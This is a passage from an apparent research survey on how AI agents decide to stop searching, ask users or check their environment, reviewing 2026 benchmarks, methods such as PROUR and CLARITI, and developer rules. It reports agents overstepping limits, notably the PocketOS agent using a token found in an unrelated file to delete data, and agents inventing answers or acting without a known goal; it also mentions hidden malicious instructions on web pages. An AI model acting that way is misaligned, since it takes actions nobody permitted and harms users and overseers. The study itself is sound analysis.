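In the development tasks, SURE-Act without this rule overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and scored 0.071 lower than the agent alone. With the rule, it overrode the agent at 23% of decision points and gained 0.034. On new task families, the version without the rule lost 0.191 with Qwen3-8B and 0.162 with Qwen3-4B. The result also depends on the rule's exact threshold. In a separate comparison on new families, handing over after two identical proposals gained 0.036, after three 0.023, and after four 0.004, while handing over after five lost 0.007.

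The training data may explain this. Each outcome measures one forced action followed by the agent's own choices, so SURE-Act learned the value of a single search but not the effect of searching at every turn. Judging each action separately can make a bad series of decisions look worthwhile or a useful series of reads look worthless.

It is unclear how much SURE-Act's judgment adds beyond the stopping rule. A simple schedule that forced one fixed kind of action about as often gained 0.008, and a direct comparison with SURE-Act was inconclusive. SURE-Act also scored 0.144 higher than a rule adapted from Ding and colleagues' method, but that rule intervened at every decision point, so the difference may be due more to when SURE-Act stops than to how it chooses.

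### Searches that agents judge useless

Agents also fail to stop when nobody is directing them. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from HotpotQA, a search tool and a limit of eight actions. In some runs the tool was broken and returned only paragraphs meant for other questions. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result had been useful, so that the question couldn't influence the run.

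The models rated the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but rarely acted on that rating. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284. When the program forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, because it could often answer without the tool.

The instructions in these runs mentioned neither the limit nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search wasn't obviously unreasonable. The researchers therefore tried several remedies:

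| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two small models barely changed. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but often before it had given a working tool a chance |
| The limit, with a countdown | Small models mostly answered on the last action. When the limit doubled, they waited twice as long and did no better |
| A written rule to stop after five useless results | Only two of four open-weight models followed it, and only partly |
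| A stated price for each search | Small models still waited for the last action. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever it had found |
| A running count of useless results | None of the three small models based its stopping on the count |
| A program that removes the search tool after five useless results | Every model answered more questions correctly when the tool was broken |

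Across a mix of working, broken and recovering tools, the enforced rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 44.8% to 47.4%. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the countdown, succeeding on 32.8% of questions compared with 23.7% under the enforced rule. But an agent that waits for the deadline keeps running searches until then. Combining the countdown with the enforced rule gave all three small models their best scores.

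More capable models did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up its limit on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Extended reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop early whether or not the evidence justified stopping.

Skyrms's second assumption fails here because these agents learn the right thing from their observations but don't choose accordingly. The formula for the value of information therefore overstates what a search is worth to them, since it counts the benefit of a decision they won't make. A good rule for when to start searching can't correct this, so the program also has to enforce when they stop.

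### How many failures are enough

One useless result is weak evidence that a tool is broken. Suppose, again for illustration, that a search tool has a 50% chance of being permanently broken, and that a working one still returns something useless 40% of the time. A useful result adds 10 units of utility and each search subtracts 0.5.

| Useless results so far | Chance that the tool works | Expected gain from the next search |
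|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.4 |

After three useless results, the next search is worth less than the penalty for running it, so the agent should stop. If the penalty were only 0.05, the agent should continue until it had seen six useless results. EnvProbe limits probing to a quarter of the available steps, regardless of what the probes have found.

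The right threshold also depends on how tools fail. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of five for tools that recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five failures, enforcing the rule made the agent give up just too early and lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by about 21 percentage points.

An agent may also need to stop observing while its observations are still accurate and useful. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent pays to inspect options before choosing one. An untrained agent found the best option early but inspected all 14, paid 134 and ended with −40.71. After training, it inspected only eight, paid 27, chose the same option and ended with 66.29. The trained agent reasoned, correctly in this case, that a much better option was unlikely.

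Stopping too early can also hurt performance. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, tested 13 models on maps that the models could see only one square at a time. The models that wasted the fewest moves when they needed to explore were by far the most successful. How well they used what they had already found made almost no difference. The goal was hidden, so an agent that explored badly couldn't succeed, but the same is true of many searches for a fact.

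A stopping rule must also specify what the agent does next. Zhang and colleagues' test penalized a wrong answer no more than a missing one, so the agent lost nothing by guessing. If the agent learns nothing from five reads about whether anyone uses the old project folder, the chance that someone does is still 5%, and deleting it still has an expected result of −40.5. The program should then let the agent finish only by asking someone or leaving the folder alone.

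## Whether the missing fact lies with the world or the user

In the calculations for the old project folder, the agent could get the same fact by reading the environment or asking the user. Often only one of these can work, so an agent that knows it lacks a fact also has to work out where to get it.

Missing information is world-side if tools or documents can reveal it, such as whether anyone has a file open. It is user-side if it is a preference, intention or permission that only a person can supply, such as whether the user wants to keep the early drafts.

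### Four hard cases

Many requests lack both facts that the agent must find in the environment and facts that it must get from the user. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds that the user ordered several shirts, so it has to ask which one to return. If it then finds that the larger size is out of stock or that the price has risen, it has to ask again. Each question depends on something the agent had to look up first, so it couldn't have asked them all at the start.

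*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who wants a later flight. An agent that only asks questions learns what the customer prefers, but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. One that only uses its tools finds the booking and the available flights, but books the wrong flight because it never asks what "later" means.

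| Request | What tools can show | What only the user can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Return "the shirt", when the user bought two | Both orders, and whether each shirt can still go back | Which shirt |
| Change to a "later" flight | The booking, the fare rules and the free seats | Whether "later" means later that day or another date |
| Buy an item whose price has risen | The new price | Whether the new price is acceptable |
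| Change an order, with no order number given | The number, if the agent can open the customer's account | Nothing, unless there are several orders |

The user's earlier statements can settle some of these questions. If the user has set a price limit, the agent can compare the new price with it. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user gives a limit for a coffee maker and two models qualify. If the agent asks for approval anyway, the simulated user replies that it didn't need to ask. Tools can also make a question unnecessary. If the agent checks with a tool and finds that only one of the two shirts can still be returned, it has little reason to ask which one to return.

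An order number counts as a fact about the world, even if the user knows it, because the agent can look it up with a tool. Asking the user for it usually wastes their time. But the agent can't always reach a fact about the world on its own. A customer-service agent that doesn't yet know who the user is can't open the account, so it has to ask for something that identifies them.

Users can also be wrong or need to ask someone else. In another AppWorld-UL task, the agent asks which orders to return and the user answers "my last 32", but the account has fewer than 32. The agent has to notice this and ask again, and the user then corrects the number to four. In a third task, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount doesn't match the total. The user can explain the difference only after checking with the brother.

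### How PROUR chooses where to look

PROUR, which Li, Zhang and colleagues released in September 2026, tries to work out from the model's own uncertainty whether to ask the user or check the world. Before each step of the task:

1. A model reads the conversation and proposes five interpretations of what the user wants, each without seeing the others.
2. For each interpretation, it proposes four possible next actions. A program discards invalid ones and merges duplicates into a single list.
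3. The model scores every action on the list under every interpretation. The program turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The program measures how much the interpretations disagree about the next action, and how much uncertainty remains within each one.

Strong disagreement among interpretations of the request suggests that the agent doesn't know what the user wants. If the interpretations agree but each leaves several actions open, the agent probably lacks a fact about the environment.

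The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p(a) is the probability of action a, then:

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one action and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two actions are equally likely. The unit is the nat. With K interpretations, let pₖ be the probabilities under interpretation k and p̄ their average over all interpretations. PROUR calculates:

user-side uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

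world-side uncertainty = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

The two add up to H(p̄), the total uncertainty about the next action. The paper uses the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only as labels for the two sources.

If user-side uncertainty is above 0.25, the program asks the user a question. Otherwise, if world-side uncertainty is above 0.20, it checks the world. If neither is above its threshold, the agent takes its next ordinary action, which may also be a read.

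An agent can't tell from its total uncertainty alone whether it needs information from the user or the environment. Suppose the airline agent is considering two interpretations of the customer's request. In the first case, it doesn't know what "later" means. In the second, the customer has said "later the same day", and the two interpretations differ only in why the customer wants the change, but the agent hasn't checked whether the fare allows changes.

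| | Meaning of "later" unknown | Fare rules unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation 1 | Later the same day: search today's flights, 100% | The customer has a meeting: rebook, 50%; refuse, 50% |
| Interpretation 2 | Another date: search tomorrow's flights, 100% | The customer wants to sleep in: rebook, 50%; refuse, 50% |
| Average | Today, 50%; tomorrow, 50% | Rebook, 50%; refuse, 50% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
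| World-side uncertainty | 0 | 0.69 |
| User-side uncertainty | 0.69 | 0 |
| PROUR's choice | Ask the customer | Check the fare rules |

The total is the same in both cases, but a question to the customer would help only in the first.

A second, smaller model then writes the question. In one mode it addresses the user. In the other it addresses a "verifier", a model with read-only tools that must cite evidence or reply that it has too little. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the question writer with this reward:

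R = ℓ(target, after the answer) − ℓ(target, before the answer)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the target text. The target is the user's true goal for questions to the user, and the next action in a reference solution for questions to the verifier. A question therefore gets a higher reward if its answer makes the target easier to predict. The simulated user in training revealed details only in reply to specific questions, so the model gained little from asking "Anything else?"

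### The analysis of 19,022 steps

To find out which kind of information agents usually lack, Li, Zhang and colleagues examined runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-5.5 labeled the steps that involved some uncertainty, and the researchers checked and corrected its labels. Of 19,022 such steps, 16,947 (89.1%) concerned world-side information and 2,075 (10.9%) user-side information.

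The largest category, with 6,438 steps, was identifying the right customer, booking or other record. Another 3,880 steps involved looking up the current state of something, and 2,356 involved checking the details of a tool call. In 645 steps, the agent asked the customer for something it could have found with its tools.

These figures support giving agents a way to check the environment as well as ask the user. They don't show that 89% of failures come from missing facts about the environment, because the count includes steps the agent handled well. A task may need ten lookups and only one user preference, but a wrong guess about that preference can still make the task fail.

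Some steps could also be classified differently. The world-side total includes 1,751 steps about calculations, where the agent may have had every fact and added them up wrongly. Leaving these out raises the user-side share only to 12%. The 6,438 steps about identifying records could change the share more, since an agent sometimes needs the customer's help to find the account. If it needed that help in all of them, which is surely an overestimate, it would have to turn to the customer in about 45% of all steps.

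### Results with PROUR

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Qwen3-8B was the agent, and it also interpreted the request, played the customer and answered the verification questions. The ask-only and check-only versions each lacked one of PROUR's two ways of getting information. In the "prompted choice" version, the model was simply prompted to choose between acting, asking and checking.

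| Method | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Ask only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| Check only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| Prompted choice | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

PROUR clearly beat the plain agent. It also led ask-only by about three points, but with so few tasks, that lead could be due to chance. Check-only did slightly better than PROUR on airline tasks but slightly worse than the plain agent on shop tasks, which suggests that customers' preferences mattered more in the shop.

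Choosing the right source accounts for only part of the gain, because an agent can still ask its question badly. When an untrained version of the small model wrote the questions, PROUR completed 22.51% of tasks. Training that model added another 5.66 points, slightly more than the untrained version's 5.11-point gain over the plain agent.

PROUR also helped three other agents, two of which were stronger than Qwen3-8B to begin with:

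| Agent | Without PROUR | With PROUR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.19% | 40.25% |
| GLM-4-32B | 16.13% | 37.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.12% | 48.20% |

Training the question writer seems to matter less here. With an untrained Qwen3-8B writing the questions, Qwen3-32B completed 38.65% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 46.90%. These comparisons don't include ask-only or check-only versions, so they don't show how much the agents gained from choosing between asking and checking. These models are all well behind the best ones now available.

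On τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark that adds telephone-company tasks, PROUR completed 29.00% of tasks without further training. The plain agent completed 16.98%, ask-only 24.83% and check-only 26.27%.

### Thresholds and the fixed order

The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.20 suit Qwen3-8B but not necessarily other models. The same procedure gave 0.20 and 0.08 for GLM-4-32B, which completed 37.00% of tasks with its own thresholds and 33.26% with Qwen3-8B's. Anyone who changes the underlying model therefore needs a new set of labeled examples.

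Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds that best matched labels on 240 steps, but those labels also have a weakness. Under the labeling instructions, a request for the customer's email address or order number counts as world-side, even when the agent needs the customer to supply it. This fits the definition, but a program that follows the label will then query the verifier when only the customer can help.

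With these thresholds, PROUR had a macro-F1 score of 74% on 240 airline steps that the researchers hadn't used to set them, compared with 54% for the prompted choice. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms across the three options. PROUR is much better than a plain prompt at choosing a source, but it still makes many mistakes.

PROUR always asks the user first when both kinds of uncertainty are high. Li, Zhang and colleagues reason that the agent may not know what to look up until it knows what the user wants. This makes sense if a request for a "later" flight could mean later today or next month. But if only one later flight has a free seat, or the fare doesn't allow changes, checking first would have made the question unnecessary.

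The rule still lets the agent look first in some cases. Before the agent sees the user's orders, every interpretation of "return the shirt" probably leads to the same next action, which is to list those orders, so PROUR would let the agent do that without asking. Once the list shows two shirts, the interpretations lead to different actions, and the agent asks the user.

### When entropy misleads

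Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, and a model can be confidently wrong. If every interpretation led the PocketOS agent to delete the volume, both kinds of uncertainty would be zero and PROUR would allow the deletion. All five interpretations also come from the same model and conversation, so they may share a mistaken assumption.

A model can also be uncertain about its next step when no important fact is missing. Suppose an agent needs to look up both a booking and a list of flights, can start with either, and is equally likely to choose each. The entropy is 0.69, so PROUR checks the world before the agent takes the step it would have taken anyway, which wastes only a little effort.

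Entropy doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the agent believes there is a 5% chance someone is using the old project folder, so it gives a 95% probability to deleting the folder and 5% to leaving it alone. The entropy is about 0.199, just under PROUR's threshold of 0.20, so the agent would delete the folder. But with the gains and losses used earlier, deletion has an expected result of −40.5. A system that uses PROUR would need lower thresholds for irreversible writes, or a separate estimate of the loss.

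A smaller problem is that PROUR treats all replies to the user as one action. If two interpretations call for opposite answers to a customer's question, the program detects no disagreement.

### How often agents ask

Without a system such as PROUR, many agents rarely ask the user questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 74 web tasks. About half involved finding information, and half involved taking an action such as booking a trip. A model playing one of 44 fictional people, such as a retiree or a student, rewrote each request in that person's words, often leaving out requirements or adding new ones. The agent could ask up to five questions.

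| Model | Information tasks with a question | Action tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, and 23% concerned neither. Some of the questions about stated details may still have been useful, since asking for confirmation normally involves repeating such details. On action tasks where the user wanted to review the work first, agents asked a question in 78% of runs, mostly to get confirmation.

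Asking more often didn't help by itself. Li, Cao and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, the average share of requirements met went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, success fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five tasks that had succeeded now failed because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the original task.

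In one case from the main experiment, an agent asked which year the user meant. The website had data only for 2024, but all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, and all four runs failed. In the run with the original request, the agent succeeded without asking anything. The agent could have found the available year by looking at the site, so at least part of what it asked the user was a question about the world.

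The simulated users make these results hard to apply to real people. In 78% of their answers they added details absent from the task, and in 9% they contradicted the task. Real users also think of new constraints when someone asks, but the benchmark still scores most action tasks against the original instruction. So an agent that stops because the user wants to confirm a hire first can fail the test while doing what the user wants.

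In 59.9% of the runs that scored lower than with the original request, the agent addressed the requirements the user stated but got at least one wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned. Asking the user better questions would help mainly with this second group.

### Acting without a readable task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested a more extreme gap in user-side information. They took 400 moments from the middle of agents' runs and replaced the description of the task with "xxxx". The agent still saw its earlier actions, the current observation and its available actions, and its instructions allowed it to ask the user a question instead of acting. The table shows how often it acted:

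| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. It has a command for rereading the task, and the researchers counted its use as asking.

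Acting was sometimes reasonable, because some actions only gathered information and an agent's earlier steps are evidence of what the user wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol relied heavily on such evidence. In ALFWorld, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the context suggested a next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted in 28.9% of responses.

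But earlier steps can mislead an agent, and some actions are hard to undo. In one WebShop run, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. It wrote that the user's goal was "not explicitly stated", reasoned that it must have selected grey for a reason, and bought the curtains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 WebShop responses and acknowledged in 920 of them that it lacked the user's requirements. A second model judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing goal. These agents noticed that the goal was missing but proceeded anyway, much like the agents that kept using a search tool they had rated useless.

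PROUR might miss this error. If the earlier steps strongly suggest grey curtains, all five interpretations could include them, and the program would find no disagreement.

Training may contribute to the problem. Liu, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on recorded runs and found that the models paid less attention to the task description as training went on. In most settings, the models also became more likely to repeat the recorded action even when the researchers substituted a task for which it was wrong. A modified training method that discouraged this raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

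### Tasks that need the user's answer

An agent that rarely asks can still do well on a benchmark where every instruction is complete. For AppWorld-UL, Chen and colleagues removed that advantage by changing tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, so that each required something from the user. They made the request ambiguous or impossible to carry out as stated, or added a situation that called for confirmation. Of the 516 tasks, 210 combine two or three of these changes. The simulated user answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise tells the agent to decide for itself or ask something more specific.

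The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with different access to the user's answers:

| User's answers | Tasks completed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Never given | 12.8% |
| Given if the agent asks | 41.8% |
| Given at the start | 78.1% |

GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original tasks, so most of the new difficulty came from having to get the answers. The 41.8% figure is slightly stricter than the others because it counts a task only if the agent also asked every required question.

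GPT-5.5 asked 80.4% of the required questions when a request was impossible and 75.1% when it needed confirmation, but only 51.0% when the request was ambiguous. One likely reason is that an impossible request often produces an obvious obstacle, such as an error message when the agent forwards mail to an address that doesn't exist. An ambiguous request may produce no error. If the user has two workout notes and asks the agent to attach "the" workout note, the agent can attach either one successfully.

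Some agents noticed a problem but invented an answer instead of asking the user. Others asked too vaguely for the user to help. Others received a useful answer but then forgot part of the original request, so an agent that chooses the right source can still fail to use the answer well.

### Questions that users can answer

Asking the user for a fact the agent needs doesn't help if the user doesn't know it. To study this, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information, such as error messages or version numbers, from 500 software bug reports and had GPT-5 ask questions about each one before a coding agent tried to fix the bug. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the original report but missing from the shortened one.

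By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. The answerable ones tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or do:

| Users can probably answer | Users probably can't answer |
|---|---|
| Share the stack trace (the record of where a program failed) | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Run this test and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

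Longer lists of questions didn't reliably help. As the number of questions rose, success leveled off and the answerable share fell.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained CLARITI, a small model that asks fewer and more useful questions. They tested it on 250 of the shortened reports:

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
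| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without a reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Original report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Part of its advantage seems to come from asking more often about error messages and other signs of the failure, the kind of information most closely associated with a successful fix. Such questions made up 26.4% of CLARITI's total, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

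Without the reward for answerable questions, CLARITI did barely better than an agent that asked no questions. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. But the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too small a change to explain a performance drop of more than 12 points. Removing the reward may have changed the questions in other ways.

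The measure of answerability also depends on what the original report included. A real user could probably answer some questions that the report doesn't cover, but might be unable to produce a stack trace that the report contains. The simulated user, another copy of GPT-5, was given the original report and never had to find out how to run a test.

A question the user can't answer may still be worth pursuing with another source. Few people who report a bug know the order in which a program's middleware runs, but a coding agent can usually find out by reading the code.

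## The case for looking before asking, and where it fails

Questions like the one about middleware, which the code can answer and the user can't, suggest a general rule that an agent should look before it asks. The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. A read that the agent is allowed to make can reveal the missing fact.
2. The read costs less than a question.
3. Its result is at least as reliable as a person's answer.
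4. Looking does no harm.

If all four are true, and the fact could change what the agent does next, the agent should look first. All four hold for a lot of everyday work, such as looking up an order number, but each one also fails in ordinary situations.

### Facts that no tool exposes

Agents can probably use their tools to find most of the facts they lack. In the customer-service runs that Li, Zhang and colleagues analyzed, about 89% of the uncertain steps concerned information about the world. Tools also return more than people remember. A user might recall five files in an old folder, while a listing shows all forty.

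But suppose a sales manager asks an agent to send a client a contract at the agreed price. The client agreed to a price by telephone, but nobody wrote it down, so the sales database contains only the original quote. An agent that looks there first will find the wrong price.

The search wasted time and, worse, left the agent with a plausible substitute for the missing fact. The agent can guard against this by deciding before it searches what result would answer the question. Here it needs a record that the client accepted a particular price, not just a quote. If no available tool could return such a record, the agent should ask the manager.

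### Slow reads and quick questions

Checking the environment usually takes seconds, while a question interrupts someone and may go unanswered until morning. Many questions are also unnecessary. In *PersonaCUABench*, 53% of agents' questions were about something the user had already stated.

Frequent requests for approval also reduce the attention a user can give each one. Suppose a user is willing to spend five minutes a day reviewing an agent's requests (the figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study). Three requests would get 100 seconds each, but 50 would get only six seconds each, barely enough to read a command. If the first 40 were harmless, the user has good reason to approve the rest without reading them, and the log will then record human approval for actions that nobody examined.

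Looking first can still take more work than asking. Suppose a designer tells an agent to use "the drawing the client liked" from a folder of 600. The agent could open every drawing and search months of messages for the client's comments, but the designer could name the file in five seconds if asked.

The better order depends on the cost of each source and on its chance of providing the answer. Let c be the cost of a read and p the chance that it reveals the fact. Let k be the cost of a question and q the chance that the person knows the answer. If the agent turns to the other source only when one fails, the expected costs are:

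look first: c + (1 − p)k

ask first: k + (1 − q)c

Looking first is cheaper when:

c ÷ p < k ÷ q

| Missing fact | c | p | c ÷ p | k | q | k ÷ q | Cheaper first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone has a file open | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | Look |
| Which of 600 drawings the client liked | 12 | 0.6 | 20 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | Ask |
| Whether the user wants to keep the early drafts | 1 | 0 | no finite value | 5 | 1 | 5 | Ask |

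In the extreme case of a preference the user has never expressed, p is zero because no read can reveal it. A question that few people could answer has a small q, which favors looking. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions about bug reports were answerable. With q at 0.37, a read that takes a fifth as much effort as a question is the more efficient first step if it has more than about a 7% chance of success.

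The formula assumes that both sources are equally reliable and that a failed read doesn't change the chance that the person knows. It also treats each question separately, although asking three questions in one message may be little more trouble than asking one. A slow reply matters less if the agent has other work while it waits.

### Pages that are wrong or written to mislead

People misremember, and their beliefs go out of date. The AppWorld-UL user who asked to return the "last 32" orders was wrong about the number, which a database would have recorded correctly.

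A user may also approve an action only because the agent has described it wrongly. An agent that has confused the production database with a test copy may ask, "May I empty the test database?" The user will probably agree, because the question names the wrong database. This is a good reason to look first even when the agent will also have to ask.

Still, looking something up is sometimes less reliable than asking the user. A restaurant's website may list last year's opening hours, while a user who ate there yesterday may know the current ones. The problem is worse when someone wants the agent to believe something false. Suppose an agent checks a supplier's bank details on a web page linked from the invoice it has to pay. If a fraudster wrote the invoice, they probably wrote the page too. The account numbers will match either way, so a match doesn't show that the invoice is genuine.

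The company's own payment records are a better source, because the fraudster didn't write them. Suppose the details match those records for 95% of genuine invoices and 1% of fraudulent ones. A match then reduces the chance of fraud to about 0.02%, while a mismatch raises it to about 29%. After a mismatch, the agent should ask the colleague who deals with that supplier rather than read more of the linked website, which would add no useful evidence.

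A page can also contain commands. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the things that can mislead an agent (OpenAI, 2025). An agent that ignores every such command can still believe a false account number, so it needs a separate defense against false facts.

### Reads that do harm

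A read action can have unintended side effects. Suppose an agent opens an email to check whether a supplier has replied, and the mail program marks the message as read. The user, who checks only unread messages, never answers it. The agent could mark the message as unread again, but it couldn't take back any read receipt the program had already sent to the supplier. Many mail systems let a program fetch a message without marking it as read, so an agent can often avoid this harm if its tools support that option.

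Private data is harder to deal with, because the agent can't undo having read it. To find out when a colleague will be back, an agent might open a personnel file and learn that she is on medical leave. That fact is now in the agent's context and may end up in a log, a summary or a message to the rest of the team. If the agent later opens a malicious web page, hidden instructions might get it to send the information to a stranger. The colleague's shared calendar would have shown only the date of her return. The agent should therefore choose the narrowest read that can answer its question.

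Some reads require access that the task didn't grant. The PocketOS agent found its access token in a file unrelated to its task. Searching for a credential is technically a read, but the agent was looking for a way to do something its own access didn't allow. An agent that is blocked by missing access should report it, but one that treats every read as harmless may search for credentials instead.

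### Why observation can't supply permission

Permission is a decision by someone with the authority to make it. The ability to act is weak evidence of permission, because an agent often has that ability whether or not anyone has given permission. Administrators tend to grant access in large bundles, so an account that can edit one folder on a shared server can often edit the others. An agent that opens a colleague's folder has learned how the server is configured, but not whether the colleague would accept changes to the files.

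Access is better evidence of permission when someone grants it for a specific task. If a manager asks an agent to update the newsletter and gives it an account that can edit only the newsletter, the manager has clearly allowed those edits. Happening to find a token doesn't show that anyone has allowed the agent to use it.

The distinction also has a place in the mathematics of decisions. An agent has a belief b(s) about the state of the environment and chooses from a set of actions A. Permission restricts the agent to a smaller set, P. The best it can do is:

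V = max over a in P of Σₛ b(s) U(a, s)

Further reads improve the agent's belief about the environment's state, b(s), but they don't add any actions to P, the set of actions it is permitted to take. An agent could be certain that nobody will ever need a colleague's files again and still have no permission to delete them. Reads are actions too, so P also limits where the agent may look.

An agent can, however, observe that somebody has already given permission, for example by finding a written policy, an approved request or an earlier message from the owner. If nobody has made the decision, the agent can't settle it by reading more. Claude Opus 4.7 ran into this limit in Anthropic's exercises when it assumed that a real company had agreed to take part.

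An agent that needed explicit permission for every step would be useless, and a request normally covers the ordinary steps needed to carry it out. A user who asks an agent to fix a failing test, for example, has allowed it to open the source code. It is less clear whether an agent may act on a confident prediction that someone would agree. Such a prediction is probably enough for a small edit to the user's own file. It is a much weaker basis for deleting a colleague's work, because the colleague might have objected and would find out only when it was too late.

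### What developers tell their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules that bear on whether an agent should look or ask. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wants a model to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This resembles a value-of-information test. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, also describes agents as "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

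The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on the time lost by waiting and the danger of the action. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, it should look for ways to keep working, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic considers stopping for confirmation most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. It also wants Claude to treat instructions in documents and tool outputs as information, not commands.

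Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027, so it doesn't explain how current models behave. The draft would bar models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent without access to a backup server would therefore have to report that it couldn't finish instead of looking for another password.

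Under these rules, an agent stops for different reasons. OpenAI's rule depends on whether the action rests on a guess about the user's wishes, and Anthropic's depends on how destructive the action might be. Microsoft's applies when the agent can finish only by getting around a restriction. An agent could reasonably follow all three, because they cover different mistakes. None of them specifies whether the agent should look or ask first when it can do both. They also allow an agent to proceed without doing either, as long as it discloses its assumptions.

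### Going ahead on a stated assumption

An agent that lacks a fact can pick the most likely answer, continue, and tell the user what it assumed. An earlier version of the Model Spec included this option. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, studied how often agents do this. They had 18 models perform 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times each. A simulated user answered the agents' questions and reacted to their work. Another model then labeled each of the 4,644 runs on 23 kinds of behavior. One of these was the agent's response to the first missing fact that could have changed the result:

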